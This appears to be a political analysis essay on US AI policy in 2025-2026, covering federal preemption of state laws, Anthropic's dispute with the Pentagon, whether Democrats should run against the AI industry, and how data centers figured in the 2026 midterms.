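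This was a much better offer than the moratorium because it included a federal rule, a time limit and a narrower target. Yet other House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times, and labor unions and consumer advocates also objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Democrats also had a reason to wait, since they could expect more influence over the bill if they won the midterms.

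The administration sent mixed signals about how much regulation it wanted. In May, officials were considering a formal government review of new AI models, similar to the Biden policy that Trump had revoked. By September, David Sacks, the investor Trump had appointed as his AI and crypto czar, was dismissing the alarm about AI as a political ploy. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested someone had "orchestrated" a researcher's much-publicized resignation from Anthropic.

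As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law that overrides state AI laws. Bills it doesn't pass by the start of January will expire, and their sponsors will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks the elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. A deal is conceivable because Trump wants to override state laws, many Democrats want safety rules, and neither can get a law without the other. Such a law would probably regulate the industry more than the tech right had hoped when it backed Trump.

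### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was never part of the tech right. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and it presents itself as more careful about safety than its rivals. It had opposed the ten-year moratorium. In the fall of 2025, Sacks accused it of trying to manipulate the government with "fearmongering", and the company annoyed the White House by objecting to some uses of its technology, including surveillance, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

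Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over a contract. AEI's *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War* describes a Pentagon memo that required every contract for AI services to permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. Anthropic wanted to keep two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that if it didn't accept his terms, he would cancel the contract, declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, or force it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act. The last two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Claude as a danger to the military and the other treats it as essential.

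Personal mistrust also played a part. Read's *What Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon tells us* recounts what officials told the press anonymously. In one account, a senior official put a hypothetical question to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Pentagon officials understood his answer as "call me". Another senior defense official, who had been briefed on the discussion, said they were astounded by it.

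Anthropic refused the terms, and Hegseth carried out the second threat. In letters dated 3 March, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws that Congress wrote to protect federal systems from foreign adversaries. Quartz (2026) reports that no American company had received the label before. The administration also ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, and Anthropic lost a $200 million contract, according to Minevich's *Anthropic just sued the Pentagon* (2026).

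The Pentagon had a reasonable case on the contract. Elected governments decide how to use their armed forces within the law, and a general can't rely on a supplier that may object to a mission. But the Pentagon could buy elsewhere, and within hours of the break OpenAI announced its own agreement with it. The supply chain label went further and punished Anthropic. Duffy, in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, calls the label legally dubious and notes that Congress was largely absent and other industry leaders stayed silent.

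Anthropic sued in March. The first rulings differed, partly because different courts review the two laws. In late March, a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the designation under one law, along with the order to federal agencies, while the case continued. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other law.

Trump told states not to burden AI developers, but he also ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic, one of the most advanced developers, so his administration does not simply serve the AI industry as a whole. The dispute is weaker evidence that he rewards friends and punishes critics, because the "any lawful use" demand applied to every AI supplier. The severity of the penalty is harder to explain without politics, given Sacks's attacks on the company months earlier. Either way, light regulation did not protect Anthropic from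 the government as a customer.

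## Whether Democrats should run against the AI industry

In December 2025, Politico published a report headlined "Americans hate AI. Which party will benefit?", in which Democratic lawmakers and political professionals urged their party to become, in Politico's words, "proudly, loudly, without reservations, anti-AI". Levitz replied in Vox the same week that they had misread the polls.

### Levitz's case

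The operatives reasoned that voters dislike data centers, blame them for high electricity bills and fear for their jobs. They thought Trump was too close to the technology industry to speak for these voters, so Democrats could win over blue-collar and white-collar workers together. In their view, the party would have to define itself against the technology, because light regulation and a friendly tone toward the companies would not be enough.

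Levitz accepts that voters are uneasy about AI. He cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2025 in which 71% worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. In a Gallup poll, 80% of respondents preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, while 9% preferred developing AI as fast as possible.

Levitz objects to the word "hate". In a poll by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic data firm, 40.1% were optimistic about AI and 35.6% pessimistic. Navigator, a left-leaning pollster, found in December that 49% of voters viewed it favorably and 41% unfavorably. Politico had cited a Pew finding that only 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, but Levitz points out that only 35% expected a negative one and concludes that two-thirds expected good or neutral effects. That reading is generous to AI, since pessimists outnumbered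 optimists two to one and the rest may include people with no opinion.

Levitz is more persuasive about what voters want from AI policy. In Gallup's polling, 79% said it was important for the United States to have the world's most advanced AI, and 56% wanted the government to spend more on AI research. A party that opposed AI without reservations could hardly offer voters either. Levitz also argues that AI had low salience, since few voters put it among their main concerns and 75% said they had heard little or nothing about new data centers in their communities.

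Levitz's advice is milder than the Vox headline, which calls the backlash "overstated". He thinks Democrats "might still be wise to take a more adversarial posture toward AI", and accepts that the operatives' advice may prove sound. He doubts only that either party could greatly increase its support by declaring itself "unreservedly" anti-AI. A candidate who attacked the companies and promised strict rules could be following Levitz's advice, so he is closer to many of the industry's critics than the headline suggests.

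### The case for more confrontation, and for less

In *Democrats Must Oppose the AI Industry*, an article for the progressive magazine The American Prospect, Gyauch-Lewis and Moran (2025) describe AI "as currently constructed" as a bubble in waiting that enriches oligarchs, makes workers miserable and uses up energy. They oppose the industry and the way it has built the technology. A voter who wants America to lead in AI could agree with much of this, so Levitz's best argument against the "anti-AI" slogan is weaker against their position.

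Others on the left based their case on the elections of November 2025. The New Republic's *Wedge Issues* argued that opposition to data centers was "remarkably bipartisan", partly because companies were building so many in Republican states such as Indiana, Texas and Ohio. The Nation (2025) saw a "tremendous opportunity" to win back working-class voters who had lost faith in Trump. Danica Roem, a Democratic state senator in Virginia, told The New Republic that many people would split their ticket over this one issue. A conservative activist in Oklahoma thought elections there would probably flip too "if people started running on it".

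The activist's remark contains the left's best reply to Levitz on salience. Voters rarely call something a top issue before politicians campaign on it, so a December 2025 poll may have reflected the parties' silence as much as voters' indifference. But activists and politicians who fight data centers mostly meet people who care about the issue, which makes them poor judges of how many other voters do.

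Dave Vorland, who worked in Obama and Biden circles and now works with the center-left part of the tech industry, thinks Democrats have already tried running against the industry and failed. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 18*, summarizes his argument that four years of hostility to the industry lost the party working-class voters and young men who are comfortable online. Vorland calls the approach "faculty lounge populism". His best evidence is David Shor's polling from November 2025, in which the seven largest technology companies had an average net favorability of +34 while "Big Tech" stood at −2. The gap illustrates the "techlash trap", in which a politician who attacks Big Tech also attacks companies whose products voters like.

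The polling supports a narrower conclusion than Vorland draws. A rating of −2 means voters were about evenly split on Big Tech, so the label doesn't help the industry either.

Another risk, which Levitz's essay does not discuss, is that Republican voters might come to like AI if Democrats became the anti-AI party. In May 2026, Axios (2026) reported a poll in which 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. Views of AI are not yet strongly partisan, which is why operatives hope to use the issue to win Republicans over.

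### Opposition and salience in the 2026 polls

Opposition to data centers grew after Levitz wrote. He had used a November 2025 poll in which voters supported a ban on data centers near their homes by only 41% to 37%. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites a Gallup poll from March in which 71% of Americans opposed building one in their area. The two polls can't show how much opinion moved, because the first asked about a ban and Gallup asked about opposition. The Inquirer also cites better evidence of change from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, whose summer survey found local opposition up 12 percentage points since February and March.

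Some evidence also counts against his view that Americans were ambivalent about AI itself. *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats* (Angelo, 2026) reports an NBC News poll from around the start of March in which 26% of voters viewed AI positively, far below Navigator's 49%. The wording may explain part of the difference, because fewer people choose a positive answer when a poll offers a neutral one. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, let people comment freely in a survey and concluded that many Americans hate AI with a passion that multiple-choice questions can miss. It did not formally code the comments, and people with strong feelings are the most likely to comment. Levitz is probably right that the typical voter doesn't hate AI, but more people may hate it, and more intensely, than his figures suggest.

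Results on the salience of AI depended heavily on the question asked. The figures below come from Levitz's essay, Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026), and two accounts of the midterms, Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) and Gage's guide to AI politics in *The AI factions* (2026).

| Date | Poll | What it measured | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
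| December 2025 | AP-NORC | Five problems the government should prioritize | 3% mentioned technology, AI or social media | *What the public really thinks about AI* |
| December 2025 | Navigator | Voters' top five issues | 7% named AI | *What the public really thinks about AI* |
| By May 2026 | David Shor | Ranking of issues by importance | AI came 29th | Marginal Revolution |
| October 2026 | NBC News | The most important issue facing the country | 3% chose AI data centers | Reason |
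| November 2026 | NBC News exit poll | Effect of AI and data centers on the voter's choice | 56% called them a crucial or major factor | Gage |

The last two results can both be right, because a person can call any number of issues a major factor but can pick only one when asked for a single issue. Many voters cared about data centers, though very few cared about them most. Alec Tyson, a pollster at Ipsos, said before the elections that AI and data centers were not among the top issues when people were simply asked what was on their minds.

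The two 3% results don't show that salience stayed the same, because 3% was harder to reach in the NBC poll. NBC allowed one answer and counted only data centers, while AP-NORC let people name five problems and counted anything to do with technology.

In the Reason article, Christian Britschgi adds that voters dislike data centers mainly because they expect higher electricity prices, and that the cost of living was the top concern in NBC's October poll. He takes this as proof of how much data centers mattered. The same evidence also helps Levitz's case, because a candidate could win over voters angry about power bills by promising lower bills, without opposing AI.

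### AI in the midterms

By the summer, candidates had begun to speak out. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* reported that the backlash against data centers had turned both Democrats and Republicans into AI skeptics. Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for Senate in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium on building data centers. His Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, had campaigned against them in his primary, although OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026) noted that they were not central to his pitch. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races aired ads against technology companies or data centers, according to a count cited in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026).

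Democrats then won by a landslide, and some observers partly credited the issue. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) pointed to Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers won governorships that Republicans had long held. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the party's victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology.

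The Senate race in South Carolina is the best example. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes how the Democrat, Annie Andrews, ran ads that called the Republican incumbent "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about Trump's data center than about living costs. The incumbent, who had received $4.5 million in AI money, lost. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost too.

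But it is hard to isolate the effect of one issue in a landslide. Newsweek rated members of Congress on AI and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had been "boosters" of the technology, though most Republicans in Congress were too. If about 70% of them were positive about AI, as the NOTUS database suggests, we would expect ten or eleven of any 15 losers to be boosters even if AI hadn't affected their races.

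The ballot measures are clearer evidence of opposition. Local voters decided 41 measures on data centers, most of them bans, moratoriums or zoning limits. The industry lost all but one according to Merchant and Gage, or all but two according to Reason. But these results are weak evidence of how much voters care about the issue, because a ballot measure puts the question to every voter, however little they have thought about it.

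CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) shows that people can dislike data centers without voting on the issue. In its exit polls, most people who opposed a local data center backed Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed one, and they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a 21-point Democratic advantage on the issue among battleground voters, in a poll for the advocacy group Climate Power. That advantage helps Democrats, but it wins them votes only from people who would otherwise have voted differently.

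Vorland's analysis of campaign ads found that Democrats who emphasized data centers tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Vorland had long argued against this kind of campaign. Britschgi's alternative explanation is that Republicans had also turned against data centers, which left Democrats little to contrast themselves with. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more willing to try the message. Either way, the analysis provides no evidence that the message won votes.

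Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, reached a conclusion close to Levitz's. Writing in Transformer, an AI policy publication sympathetic to regulation, he found that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. He still thought the result had made strong AI legislation much more likely. Two days later, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, added that AI probably contributed to issues that did decide votes, including the economy and the feeling that government serves the wealthy.

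Levitz does not appear to have revised his view in print since the midterms. His main doubt was whether an unreservedly anti-AI party would gain much support, and it still stands, partly because few Democrats tested it. Winsor complained in September that the party had done little with public anger at technology companies apart from the data center issue. But Levitz's description of voters as having barely heard of data centers is out of date, and anyone who relied on it to advise a candidate in 2026 would have underrated the issue.

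The elections also weakened one practical argument for caution, the fear of the industry's money. Gage counted $27.9 million in spending by super PACs on the industry's side and $44.4 million by groups that want to restrain AI. That fits Levitz's suggestion in January 2025 that losing the industry's support might not matter much. But technology executives can give in other ways and could spend far more in a presidential year.

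Democrats still have to decide which AI policies they support. Irwin and colleagues expect them to split, since many different kinds of Democrats won and they agree on little about AI. Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters chose guardrails and that the party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Sargent (2026), in *The Real Reason Obama’s Harsh Warning to Dems About AI Is So Unnerving*, thinks most Democrats have roughly the right position but defend it too narrowly to convey what is at stake.

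### What job losses could change

In his December essay, Levitz wrote that the backlash would surely grow if overinvestment in data centers caused a financial crash or if AI caused mass unemployment. The politics could then change quickly. In a discussion published by The Argument, one speaker worried that only a crisis would make AI a more important issue to voters. Another compared AI to abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans until it happened.

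Levitz's March 2026 essay in Vox gives four reasons to doubt that mass unemployment is coming:

- The jobs data showed little sign of it. Unemployment had stayed near 4% for two years, and a study of 12,000 European businesses found that those adopting AI raised productivity by 4% without cutting staff.
- Workers can stay valuable by complementing AI, even when it outperforms them at their main tasks. Translators correct its drafts, and as translation gets cheaper, customers buy more of it.
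- People will pay for a human being in some jobs. The United States still has 67,500 travel agents, decades after online booking became easy.
- AI progress may not be exponential. Claims that it is rest largely on tests by METR, a research institute that measures how long a task AI can complete. Levitz objects that its tasks are simpler than real work and that it compared AI with a small, unrepresentative group of engineers.

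Later events have weakened the fourth argument most. According to Irwin and colleagues, METR estimated in November that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic had doubled in a year, largely because AI was speeding up the company's own development work. Levitz said this kind of feedback loop would make past employment data a poor guide to the future. Faster progress also weakens his second argument, because a translator who corrects a model's mistakes is less useful when the model makes fewer of them.

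Some of the jobs data were already worrying in March. Levitz noted that core white-collar industries had cut their staff by 1.9% between November 2022 and January 2026, which is unusual outside a recession. He mainly blamed the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases. Hiring in these industries began to fall soon after the increases started in March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and finance and technology are especially sensitive to rates.

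High interest rates are a good explanation of how the decline in white-collar employment began, because at the end of 2023 fewer than 10% of large businesses even planned to use AI in the next six months. Levitz wrote that job openings had started to rebound once the Fed cut rates, so if rates were the main cause, white-collar employment should recover too. If the decline continued despite lower rates, AI would be a likelier cause.

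Even if AI shrinks white-collar employment, the political effect may be limited if companies mostly stop hiring instead of laying people off. A mass layoff has a date, a place and a company to blame, but a graduate who can't find a first job may not know whether AI had anything to do with it.

Worry about jobs is also more partisan than opposition to data centers. In a survey reported by ScienceBlog, half of employed Democrats feared losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 32% of employed Republicans. A campaign about AI and jobs might therefore do more to rally Democrats than to win over Republicans, unless the losses spread to people who are not yet worried.
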